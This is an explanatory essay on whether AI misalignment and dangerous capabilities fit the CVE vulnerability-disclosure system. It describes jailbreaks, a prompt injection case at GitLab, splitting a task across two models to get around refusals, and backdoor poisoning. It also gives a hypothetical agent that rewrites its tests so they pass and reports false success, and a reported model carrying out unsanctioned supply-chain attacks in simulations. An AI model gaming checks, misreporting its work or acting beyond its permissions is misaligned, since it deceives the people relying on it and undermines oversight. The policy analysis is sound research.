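# Whether misalignment and dangerous capabilities can be treated as vulnerabilities

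## What is a vulnerability, and what happens when one is reported?

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone violate a system's security policy, the rules about who may read, change or run what. (Official definitions differ slightly.) Most vulnerabilities start as programming mistakes, and outsiders find many of them. Under the software industry's settled routine, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder should privately tell the company or project that made the software, allow time for a fix, then publish the finding.

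In a paper for Aspen Digital, a technology-policy programme of the Aspen Institute, four employees of the cable company Comcast describe the early years of vulnerability reporting. Researchers sometimes published flaws at once, some vendors denied that the flaws existed, and users suffered as a result. According to the paper, this changed in the late 1980s, when Carnegie Mellon University set up the Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center (CERT/CC) to receive reports and pass them on. International standards followed, as did some legal protection for researchers acting in good faith.

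People who test AI models now also find that a model can do something dangerous, or that it tends to act against the intentions of its developer or users. Some developers and policy writers have turned to the disclosure routine to handle these findings. Whether it can handle them depends on what the routine requires to work, which is easiest to see with an ordinary bug.

### One bug in curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and also a library that other programs build in. It has more than twenty billion installations. In early 2020 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, rewrote the part that connects through a SOCKS5 proxy, a go-between server that passes traffic on to its destination. Stenberg (2023), in *How I made a heap overflow in curl*, explains what went wrong. SOCKS5 accepts host names (the "example.com" part of a web address) of at most 255 bytes. When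 curl met a longer one, it was supposed to look up the address itself instead of handing the name to the proxy, and a variable recorded that choice. But the function paused whenever the proxy was slow to answer, and each time it resumed, its opening lines set the variable back to its original value. The code then copied the overlong name into a block of memory that could be too small for it.

Data that runs past the end of a memory block overwrites whatever is stored next to it, and an attacker who chooses the data can sometimes crash the program or take it over. Here the attacker would need to control a web server that the victim's software visited through such a proxy, and have the server redirect the software to an address with a host name between 16 and 64 kilobytes long. Real host names are far shorter, so normal use never exposed the mistake. It stayed in the code for 1,315 days, and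 the project's automatic code checkers missed it.

On 30 September 2023 Jay Satiro reported it privately through HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for bug reports. Satiro also analysed the flaw and wrote the patch, and received $4,660, the largest reward the project had paid. On 3 October the curl team alerted a private mailing list for the makers of Linux and similar operating systems. One of them, Red Hat, opened its own record of the bug the same day. On 11 October the team released curl 8.4.0, in which an overlong name produces an error, and published the advisory *CVE-2023-38545* (2023). The advisory listed the affected versions, gave workarounds for people who could not upgrade, and credited Satiro. Its title is the flaw's identifier in the public catalogue of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which people use to make sure they are discussing the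 same flaw.

The bug's details stayed secret for almost eleven days. A few hours before publication, a patch that Red Hat had left publicly visible revealed some of them, and Red Hat apologised. After publication, each company that includes curl in its products still had to ship the fix. BellSoft's entry for the bug links to notices from Apple, Siemens and the data-storage company NetApp, among others. The reference numbers of NetApp's two notices are dated 27 October 2023 and 1 February 2024, the later one nearly four months after curl released the fix.

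CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* supplies the standard vocabulary for all this. The finder identifies the flaw and a reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor, which is whoever created or maintains the product. Deployers, whom most people would call users, install the fix. A coordinator may help the parties reach one another, above all when a flaw affects many vendors at once. Satiro was finder and reporter and did the vendor's repair work as well, which is common enough in free software. CERT/CC divides the process into six phases:

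1. discovery
2. reporting
3. validation and prioritisation, in which the vendor or coordinator checks that the report is accurate and decides how urgent it is
4. remediation, ideally a patch
5. public awareness
6. deployment

Governments have endorsed coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The guide advises vendors to acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two or three business days, and to promise not to sue over good-faith research. It also advises against blanket confidentiality agreements and "silent fixes", patches that users are less likely to install because they repair a flaw without mentioning it.

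### What the routine takes for granted

The procedure depends on five assumptions, all of which held for the curl bug. First, the defect was discrete: Satiro could point to the faulty lines, and anyone could check whether a given version contained them. Second, a vendor was responsible for the code and had an address for reports and the authority to make changes. Third, a fix existed that left the rest of curl working as before. Fourth, secrecy was useful because a potential attacker could use the information and probably did not have it yet. Fifth, secrecy could end once users had a patch to install, because telling them about the flaw then did more good than hiding it.

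A more dangerous bug shows more clearly how much the last two matter. On 29 November 2025 Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, that let a stranger run code on an affected server. It scored 10.0 out of 10 for severity. According to React (2025), security staff at Meta confirmed it the next day. By 1 December a fix existed, and the React team was working with hosting companies on temporary protections for their customers. On 3 December the team published the fix and the warning, but held back technical details until more people had updated. *React2Shell* (Davidson, 2025) records that working attack code was circulating about 30 hours later. The embargo, the agreed period of secrecy, had given defenders four days to prepare. After that, users needed the patch to protect their servers before attackers reached them.

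Embargoes have limits even in ordinary software. CISA and its partners warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the same flaw on their own, and that each extra participant makes a leak more likely. The other assumptions also fail at times. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Daniel Larson of CISA described AI tools finding flaws in abandoned projects, where nobody is clearly responsible for even assigning an identifier. Other speakers said that maintainers were struggling to check and fix what the tools found. Any comparison with AI findings should therefore consider how this routine works in practice, including its gaps.

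### A model that can attack and a model that deceives

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would cause serious harm if misused. In April 2026 Anthropic, an AI developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could write exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the company's previous model, Opus 4.6. The researchers gave each model a set of flaws in the Firefox web browser, all of which Firefox's maker had since patched, and asked for exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way to take over a remote machine, and had a complete exploit by morning. The UK government's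 AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its own tests that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it access.

The capability is dual-use, since the skill used to build an attack can also find flaws so that someone can fix them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws in other people's software, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It began reporting these through the usual process, with a limit of 90 days plus a further 45 before it publishes details. Each flaw was a specific mistake in a specific program. The model's ability to find them was a different kind of discovery, and arguably the more important one. Anthropic had no maintainer to report it to and no patch to wait for, and instead restricted the model to selected companies and open-source developers.

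More often a developer releases a capable model behind a safeguard, a measure that stops it from using a capability for some requests. The developer may train the model to refuse, or run a separate filter on its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past the safeguard, such as presenting a forbidden request as fiction or authorised testing. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in the safeguard, but the refusal rate doesn't measure what the model could do for someone whose request got through.

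A misaligned disposition is a tendency to pursue aims, or use means, that the developer and users did not intend. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a program until all its automated tests pass. The agent fails to find the fault, rewrites the tests so that they always pass, and reports that the repair is complete. Nobody has broken into anything, and the agent has deceived only the person who gave it the job. The agent could have honestly reported that it failed, so the problem is not a lack of ability.

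Testers have measured tendencies of this general kind. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with a component that other people's software relies on. The behaviour was unauthorised action, not deception of a user. The form of the result matters for disclosure. A bug report for curl could name the lines at fault, but this result is a frequency over many runs, which may shift with the task and the wording of the instructions.

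### Why there is no line to correct

This is because of how developers make these models. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. A training program feeds the model a passage of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. In a later phase, the developer gives the model tasks and scores the results using human raters, other models or automatic checks, and similar adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers write the training program and choose the data and the scoring, but they do not write the resulting behaviour. Whatever the model has learned about memory errors, or about satisfying a grader, is spread across parameters that also produce much of its other behaviour.

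Either finding may therefore count as a property of the system rather than a defect in its code. The training program can run exactly as intended and still produce a model that writes exploits. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to do so; Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. AISI sees a wider trend in the same direction, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a news report on a rival model from OpenAI. The agent that doctored its tests may also have learned to do so without anyone intending it. If a scoring system rewards passing tests and seldom catches cheating, training will favour cheating. One could fairly call that scoring system defective, and an engineer could correct it, but a model that had already learned from it would not change until someone trained it further.

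Security specialists noticed the mismatch before the 2026 models arrived. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) write that software flaws have clear remedies, while problems in a trained model may require retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. They add that people expect such models to make some mistakes. The maker of a spam filter learns almost nothing from one missed email, but an easy way to evade the filter is worth reporting. CERT/CC has run into the same difficulty when coordinating disclosures. Its *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* says that AI systems are often opaque "even to the developers who created them", and that in talks with the AI community it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability might mean.

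### Borrowed language

AI developers had adopted the language of disclosure well before this. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs of text, but released only a small version, citing the risk of misuse. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November, while people argued over whether the caution had been worthwhile. The delay resembled an embargo without a patch, because it gave other people nine months to prepare for the full model but did not make the model less capable.

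In 2023 Anthropic called for a "responsible disclosure process" between AI developers and cited coordinated vulnerability disclosure as the precedent. Its statement, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, describes companies telling one another about significant risks and their mitigations, and mentions a pilot with other laboratories. The title uses "vulnerabilities" broadly. A curl report goes to the one project that can fix curl, whereas Anthropic's reports would go to competitors because their models might carry the same risk. The arrangement is most useful when the company that finds a risk can also share a mitigation.

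An Aspen Digital paper by Comcast authors extends the precedent of vulnerability disclosure in another way. It proposes similar public rules for deciding which organisations get early access to models with strong cyber capabilities. Comcast has a stake in the answer because it runs communications networks and would be a natural candidate for such access. Still, the proposal would ration the capability while defenders prepare, and it doesn't mention repairing the model.

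## Do dangerous capabilities and misalignment meet the definition of a vulnerability?

Scanning tools search computers for flaws that have a CVE identifier, and many organisations require their staff to fix those flaws promptly. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, explain that US civilian agencies in effect have to patch only flaws with an identifier. The agencies' security rules refer to "known" vulnerabilities, which people usually take to mean those in the national database, and that database lists only flaws with an identifier. A finding that doesn't meet the definition of a vulnerability gets no identifier, so it prompts none of this work, however dangerous it is.

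### The official definitions and the wider ones

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect in August and bind the vendors and other organisations that assign identifiers. Their definition of a vulnerability has two parts, which this section calls the harm test and the policy test. The harm test covers weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by reading secret data, altering it or stopping the system from working. The policy test covers "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit" security policy. A semicolon joins the two parts, and the wording doesn't make clear whether a finding must pass both. The accompanying guidance lists more access for an attacker, less availability and "another violation of security policy" as examples of security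 impact. The word "another" suggests that the drafters saw the harms as kinds of policy violation.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* bases its formal definition on the policy test alone. It also gives a narrower working definition of a vulnerability as an "undesirable, exploitable, and likely unintended feature" of software or hardware that lets an attacker do things they otherwise could not. It quotes three variants from NIST, the US standards agency. One includes weaknesses that a threat source could merely trigger, and another mentions "misuse" as well as exploitation.

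In 2024, Cattell and colleagues worked from an older CVE definition that contained only the harm test. Because many reports of bias in AI models would fail that test, they proposed the term "flaw" for any "unexpected model behavior" outside the "defined intent and scope" of the design. Developers would record the intent and scope in an expanded model card, a published description of a model's purpose and limits.

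Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proposed a reporting system for AI in *FLARE-AI* and used "flaw" more broadly still. They kept the structure of CERT/CC's definition but replaced the security policy with any policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. Under this definition, a flaw can exist without an attacker and before it has caused any harm. They define "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as conditions that may lead to an incident, and note only that safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability".

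### Applying the definitions

The table applies these definitions to a memory bug in the software that runs a model, a jailbreak, a dangerous capability such as writing exploits, and a tendency to deceive, as in the agent that doctored its tests.

| Finding | Does it harm confidentiality, integrity or availability? | Does it allow violation of a security policy? | Is it model behaviour outside the stated intent and scope? | Does it allow violation of any safety or security policy? |
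|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bug in model-serving software | Yes | Yes | No, the model behaves normally | Yes |
| Jailbreak | Only if it exposes data or gives access | Disputed | Usually | Yes |
| Dangerous capability | No, the harm falls on other systems | Usually not | Only if the developer neither expected nor documented it | Only if a policy limits the capability itself |
| Tendency to deceive | Only if the deception damages data or systems | If it leads the model to exceed its permissions | Yes | Yes |

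The memory bug was a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, a toolkit for building and running models. It is the same type of mistake as the one in curl, and it has an ordinary CVE identifier. Spring and colleagues note that the existing system handles such bugs without difficulty.

A jailbreak is harder to classify. A developer's rule that its model must not help with cyberattacks is a policy, but it may not be a security policy. The person who gets round it already has permission to use the model, and the text they obtain need not include anyone else's data. The CVE rules also advise against treating the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. Refusal training seems to fit that description, since even OpenAI's Astra let some forbidden requests through. However, the rules make an exception for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective", so a jailbreak that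 worked on almost every request might count as a vulnerability.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or a comment, and the model follows them. An entry in GCVE's *CWE 1427* describes a case at GitLab, a service for managing software projects, where an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. The flaw has an identifier, CVE-2024-3303, and a list of affected versions. It passes both the harm test and the policy test, even though the attack works through a language model, because it lets an attacker read a discussion that GitLab's access rules put off limits.

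A dangerous capability could pass the policy test if the test is read very literally. A model that writes exploits allows people to violate security policies, and it lets attackers do things they otherwise could not, as in CERT/CC's working version of the definition. But the policies belong to other systems. When Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, the vulnerability was in OpenBSD. Similarly, under the CVE rules, some old cryptographic algorithms could count as vulnerable once computers became fast enough to defeat them, but the computers were not treated as vulnerabilities. The rules also exclude general-purpose malicious code, so even a program built to do damage is not a vulnerability for that reason alone. A dual-use capability has a weaker claim than malware, since defenders want it too.

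A policy could limit the capability itself. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that can write exploits without adequate safeguards, then releases one. The release breaks a safety policy, so the finding would probably count as a flaw under FLARE-AI's definition. Under Cattell and colleagues' definition, a capability that surprises the developer may be a flaw, but it stops being one if the developer lists it in the model card as an intended use. The CVE rules also advise against identifiers for products that were never publicly available, which would exclude a capability in a model the developer keeps to itself.

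Misaligned conduct can directly violate a security policy. The clearest example is AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such an attack would break almost any organisation's security policy and would also damage integrity. The case of the agent that rewrote its tests is more doubtful. It may have had permission to edit those files, in which case it disobeyed its instructions without breaking an access rule. One could argue that it broke an implicit policy, since any employer assumes that staff won't falsify a check, but calling that a security policy is a stretch. The agent's behaviour is plainly a flaw in both of the wider senses.

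The narrower definitions assume a separate attacker, which even the supply-chain case lacks. In an ordinary exploit, a person takes advantage of a weakness in a product. Here the model is both the product with the weakness and the party that breaks the policy. NIST's wording about a weakness that something could "trigger" fits better than wording about exploitation.

Whether a failure counts as a vulnerability can also depend on how often it occurs. Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could serve as a security policy for a learned system, but warn that security analysts may find such policies hard to reason about. One confirmed case of deception violates a developer's policy that its agent never deceives users, but if the policy tolerates a small rate, a tester needs many runs to show that the agent exceeds it. Cattell and colleagues add that some failures are so unacceptable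 that a single occurrence should count.

### The case for keeping models out of the catalogue

The most detailed argument for a strict reading is NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, sorts most proposals to assign an identifier to a model into three categories:

1. faults in the application or framework around the model, such as poor handling of user sessions, where the identifier should go to that software
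2. supply-chain problems, such as someone tampering with a model's parameters or training data, which other security mechanisms track better
3. statistical behaviours, such as memorising data, bias or susceptibility to misleading inputs, which are not vulnerabilities under the CVE definition

NVIDIA compares a jailbroken model to a database under blind SQL injection. In this attack, someone sends their own queries through a badly written website and extracts secret data from the database behind it, one bit at a time. The database answers the queries as designed, and the fault lies in the website that passed them on. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model likewise applies its parameters as trained, and that the fault lies in the application around it, which failed to detect or limit hostile requests.

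NVIDIA proposes two questions for any candidate vulnerability. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended inference function (turning inputs into outputs) in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA expects both answers to be no in almost every case, because attacks such as extracting a model's parameters or recovering its training data work on machine-learning systems in general.

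The one exception is deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data to plant a backdoor. For example, an image classifier can be made to mislabel anything with a hidden mark. The backdoor is reproducible and tied to a particular parameter file. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may warrant an identifier, although it thinks checking where data comes from will often work better.

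OpenAI draws a similar line in practice. It can assign identifiers for its own products, but its November 2025 policy (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (confident false statements) and "policy bypasses", even though OpenAI calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities" there. It asks people to report them through other channels. OpenAI also generally does not reserve identifiers for ordinary security flaws on its own servers, even serious ones, and concentrates on software that it distributes. This makes sense if identifiers are mainly meant to tell customers that they have something to install.

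By October 2025, the CVE Board had also recorded its view that most issues arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves. The CVE programme's AI working group was still drafting a position in January, according to minutes from the Board (CVE Board, 2025), and by October it had a draft playbook for companies releasing AI products.

For dangerous capabilities and for attacks that work on every model, the strict view seems right. An entry recording that a language model can be jailbroken would give users nothing to act on. Similarly, Spring and colleagues observed in 2020 that every trained model was open to misleading inputs from an attacker who knew its defences, so if this counted as a vulnerability, every released machine-learning system would carry an open identifier.

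NVIDIA's argument is weaker for misalignment. In its second question, NVIDIA assumes that behavioural problems are common to all models, but AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra differed from those for earlier OpenAI models. A company choosing between two versions could use that information. NVIDIA also says that identifiers should be for fixable weaknesses, whereas the CVE rules call for assigning them whether or not a fix exists.

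The poisoning exception is harder to reconcile with the rest of the case. A model with a backdoor also applies its parameters as trained. The difference is that an attacker put the behaviour there. A badly designed scoring system could unintentionally produce deceptive behaviour that is just as reproducible and found in just as specific a file. Two models might then deceive users in the same way, but only the one an attacker had trained would qualify. The CVE rules permit a similar distinction, since a product that someone has modified to become malicious may count as a vulnerability. This distinction is reasonable for a catalogue that tracks attacks, but less reasonable for one that warns users what a product may do.

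### The case for letting some of them in

Well before this, Spring and colleagues at CERT/CC and its parent institute had considered the opposite possibility, asking what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. Their example was a warning CERT/CC had already published about gradient descent, the standard method of training a model by adjusting its parameters step by step. Attackers can craft inputs that make classifiers trained this way give whatever answer the attacker wants.

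The paper applied the CVE rules of the time one by one. A vendor's acknowledgement would normally settle whether something was a vulnerability, but nobody owns gradient descent, so no vendor could acknowledge this one. The rules also favoured treating a violation of a product's security policy as a vulnerability. An acceptable error rate might count as such a policy, and an attacker could violate it by feeding the model inputs that would otherwise be rare. A security impact also seemed likely in at least some products. Because nobody knew a secure way to train with gradient descent, the rules pointed to a single identifier for the method, much like the one that already existed for the cryptographic algorithm MD5. The paper concluded that, by the letter of the rules, the problem deserved an identifier.

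Several of the authors and CERT/CC's analysts nevertheless thought the problem belonged in a different catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, which lists types of mistake, such as "buffer overflow", instead of individual cases. They were uneasy that the problem had no owner. They also noted that not every model receives input from attackers, and that many organisations must fix known vulnerabilities promptly, which is awkward when the only remedy is general caution. When the authors tried to score the problem's severity, they got 10.0, the same as the React flaw, and doubted that this was reasonable. The paper made no final recommendation.

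It then considered individual trained models, which suit the catalogue better because they have versions and, usually, makers. Researchers had printed a pattern on a T-shirt that hid its wearer from two widely available person-detection models. An identifier for this flaw could at least support specific advice, such as using infrared cameras. It also cited a possible precedent, CVE-2019-8760, which concerns Apple's Face ID, the feature that unlocks a phone by recognising its owner. Apple's stated remedy was to improve the machine-learning models, so an error in learned behaviour had apparently received an identifier and a fix. But Face ID exists to keep strangers out, so its errors violate a security policy in the ordinary sense.

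Other early decisions were inconsistent. Cattell and colleagues describe an identifier issued for a Proofpoint email-security product whose responses revealed enough for an attacker to build a copy of its model. A method of bypassing Cylance's malware detector got a published note from CERT/CC but no identifier.

Some companies now define "vulnerability" more broadly than NVIDIA does. Cisco's *Defining Artificial Intelligence Security Vulnerabilities* includes weaknesses "in an AI model", related software or hardware code. However, Cisco keeps the harm test and sends reports of bias to its ethics office. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* favours building AI standards into the existing security infrastructure, on the grounds that people already use it and will adopt the standards sooner.

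The current CVE rules partly support the broad view. Assigners may not decide on the type of technology alone, so they cannot refuse an identifier just because the product is an AI model. If they cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, they should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. A vendor such as OpenAI has the first opportunity to assign, but its refusal is not final. If a flaw is already public and the vendor has announced in advance that it will not assign, a supervising organisation in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists. Someone who published evidence of a model taking unauthorised actions could therefore make a respectable case for an identifier. It would be harder to make the case for a report that a model was very good at writing exploits, because the report would not identify a policy that a weakness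 in the model allowed someone to break.

### What vendors accept

Most finders, however, will encounter a vendor's own policy first. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, drawn from lists in nine AI categories by Gartner, a market-research firm. The researchers searched websites, bug-bounty platforms and standard contact files for a way to report flaws, and 96 companies (36%) had none. They collected policies from the other 168 companies, 48 of which (18% of the whole sample) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Among companies that provide models, 48% did.

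The researchers divided the relevant text from those 48 companies into 422 passages and recorded what each policy accepted or refused. Two of the researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely. The table gives some of the results as numbers of mentions.

| Type of report | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
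| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors most readily accept reports of familiar security violations. Of the findings that policies defined by a security goal, such as keeping one customer's data from another, 91% were in scope. Vendors accepted reports about what a model writes much less often. The study has no separate categories for dangerous capabilities or a tendency to deceive, so its figures are only indirect evidence about them.

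Eight vendors justified exclusions by saying that the security impact was insufficient, and seven said that the behaviour was expected. Five cited results that testers could not reliably reproduce, and two said that they could not patch the problem. One reason Google gave for rejecting jailbreaks was that they affect only the user's own session. Piao and colleagues compare such vendors to makers of spell-checkers, who aren't expected to stop their products from correcting the grammar of abusive text. The comparison fits cases where a user asks for something harmful and gets it, but not cases where an agent misleads a user who asked for honest work.

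The researchers sorted the companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" ones explain how to report AI problems, though eight of these, including OpenAI, only point to an alternative channel without rewards. Another 115 have a reporting channel but don't mention AI, and 103 are "restrictive", nearly all because they have no channel. Companies that don't mention AI may still act on reports about it. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code, even though its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities. The researchers also could not see the rules of private bounty programmes, and their sample leans towards established companies.

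Piao and colleagues matched 320 entries in a public database of AI incidents to vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. Because the database relies heavily on news coverage, it probably over-represents newsworthy incidents and under-represents security failures that attract little attention. Piao and colleagues recommend tracking problems such as discrimination and misinformation through dedicated safety channels, but do not argue that vendors should treat them as vulnerabilities.

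### What the CVE list contains

The CVE catalogue so far contains few problems with model behaviour. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, classified about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025 using a system of AI agents, in which one part proposed a category and another criticised the choice. About 1.57% of entries, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Two-thirds of these were traditional flaws in the software used to build and run AI systems. The other 670 or so, 0.52% of all entries, involved attacks specific to AI, and their number began to grow in 2024. Maugeri cautions that short catalogue entries often omit the details needed to classify them and recommends using the full advisories.

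Other counts differ because researchers disagree on what counts as an AI-related vulnerability. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* reports 6,086 among 330,239 entries, including 2,130 disclosed in 2025. In a separate analysis, Trend Micro used language models to verify each entry and worked with 2,986. Just over 1,000 of those were from 2025, about half the *Fault Lines* figure for that year.

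The AI Vulnerability Database, a specialist catalogue open to volunteer contributions, has not filled the gap. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) found 40 public vulnerability entries in it, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. The database concentrates on weaknesses that arise during development and does not cover deployment, when an agent's deception of its users would cause harm.

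## Is the danger in the model or in the system around it?

A CVE entry lists a product and its affected versions. This was easy for the curl bug because the faulty lines were in curl wherever someone installed it. A report that a model can write exploits also names a product, but it is less clear that the danger lies in that product.

### The phishing email

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the danger usually isn't in the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails people to trick them into opening something harmful. The email might say that a project deadline is near and ask the reader to open an attachment. An honest colleague could send the same words. The harmful part is the attachment, which the fraudster doesn't have to show the model. Without seeing it, the model could be sure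 of refusing every phishing email only if it refused to write emails at all.

Their other examples work the same way. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary biology, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add a misleading slant afterwards. A stronger safeguard would not stop this misuse, because it does not bypass a safeguard as a jailbreak does. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences, such as email scanners, belong mainly where people use the outputs. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

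Later evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on circumstances, though not every detail of their argument. They wrote that information about making pathogens was readily available online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes two studies that bear on this. In one, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet, which suggests the model added something to what was online. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed several stages of the practical work. The same model may therefore be of little help to a novice but a good deal of help to a trained team with its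 own laboratory.

### Two safe models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that testing models one at a time can miss danger. They paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that usually accepted them but often did the work badly. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is harmless on its own and an easy part that is harmful, so they gave the difficult part to the strong model and the easy part to the weak one.

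In one test, the task was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. The pair of models that gained most from being combined succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model exceeded about 3% alone. Weak models that could already do about a quarter of the tasks unaided gained less. Another AI model graded the results, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but a grading error is unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

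Someone who finds such a combination has no obvious party to notify. The strong model's developer would see only innocent requests in its records, and none of its safeguards would have failed. The weak model's developer could fairly reply that its model can't do the job on its own. Attackers also chain flaws in ordinary software, but each of those flaws is a defect that some vendor can fix.

A safety assessment of a model can also become outdated. In these tests, success generally rose as either model in the pair improved, so a new release elsewhere could make an older model more dangerous even if nobody changes it. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing a model for as long as it is in use. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected harm from a system's behaviour over a given period. Under that definition, too, a change in deployment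 can change the risk even if the model stays the same.

### What a model adds

The danger also depends on what people could already do without the model. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds over tools that are already available. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it, based on methods from computer security:

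1. name the threat and the likely attackers
2. establish the risk that exists without the model
3. describe the existing defences
4. look for evidence that the model adds to the risk
5. judge how easily defences could adapt
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties

The group applied these steps to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It judged their marginal risk to be substantial for sexual images of people made without their consent, but low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for that. The judgement on software flaws was about the models of early 2024, so it is weak evidence about a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

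The answer depends heavily on the baseline, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 attempts at some attack succeed without AI, 20 succeed with the models on the market, and 23 would succeed with a new model. The new model adds 3 successes per 1,000 compared with existing models, but 18 compared with a world without AI. If four more models follow and each adds another 3, every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of 3 per 1,000, even though the total has reached 35, seven times the level without AI.

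Alaga and Chen (2025) warn of this pattern in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, and found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Such a policy could let a company weaken its safeguards once a rival released a similar model with less protection. They remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

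It is still sensible for a company to consider marginal risk when deciding whether to withhold a model, because withholding it achieves little if attackers have an equally good substitute. But a finding of marginal risk makes a poor catalogue entry, because it needs a date and a baseline and may be wrong after the next model launch. The curl advisory, by comparison, remains true of the affected versions whatever other companies release.

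### Hazards

Engineers of aircraft and chemical plants faced a similar problem long before AI. Nancy Leveson of MIT argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on its own, but must know the plant around it to judge whether it is safe. A gun that may harm nobody when fired in an empty desert is dangerous in a crowded shopping mall, though it is equally reliable in both places.

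Accidents can happen even when every part meets its specifications. The Mars Polar Lander's legs normally produced a stray signal as they unfolded. The software was designed to treat that signal as a sign of landing, so it shut down the engines too early and the spacecraft crashed.

System-safety engineers therefore analyse hazards instead of broken parts. Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss when combined with worst-case conditions in the system's environment. She rejects the looser definition, anything with the potential to do harm, because it covers almost everything. It would include any plane in flight, since the plane could crash, but air transport requires planes to fly. Under Leveson's definition, the hazard is two planes flying closer together than the minimum separation.

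By this standard, a model's ability to write exploits is like the plane in the air, since defenders want the ability too. The hazard would be a combination of conditions, such as unvetted people using the model without monitoring while widely used software still contains flaws it can exploit. With the hazard defined this way, the developer can reduce it by restricting access, and maintainers can reduce it by fixing their software.

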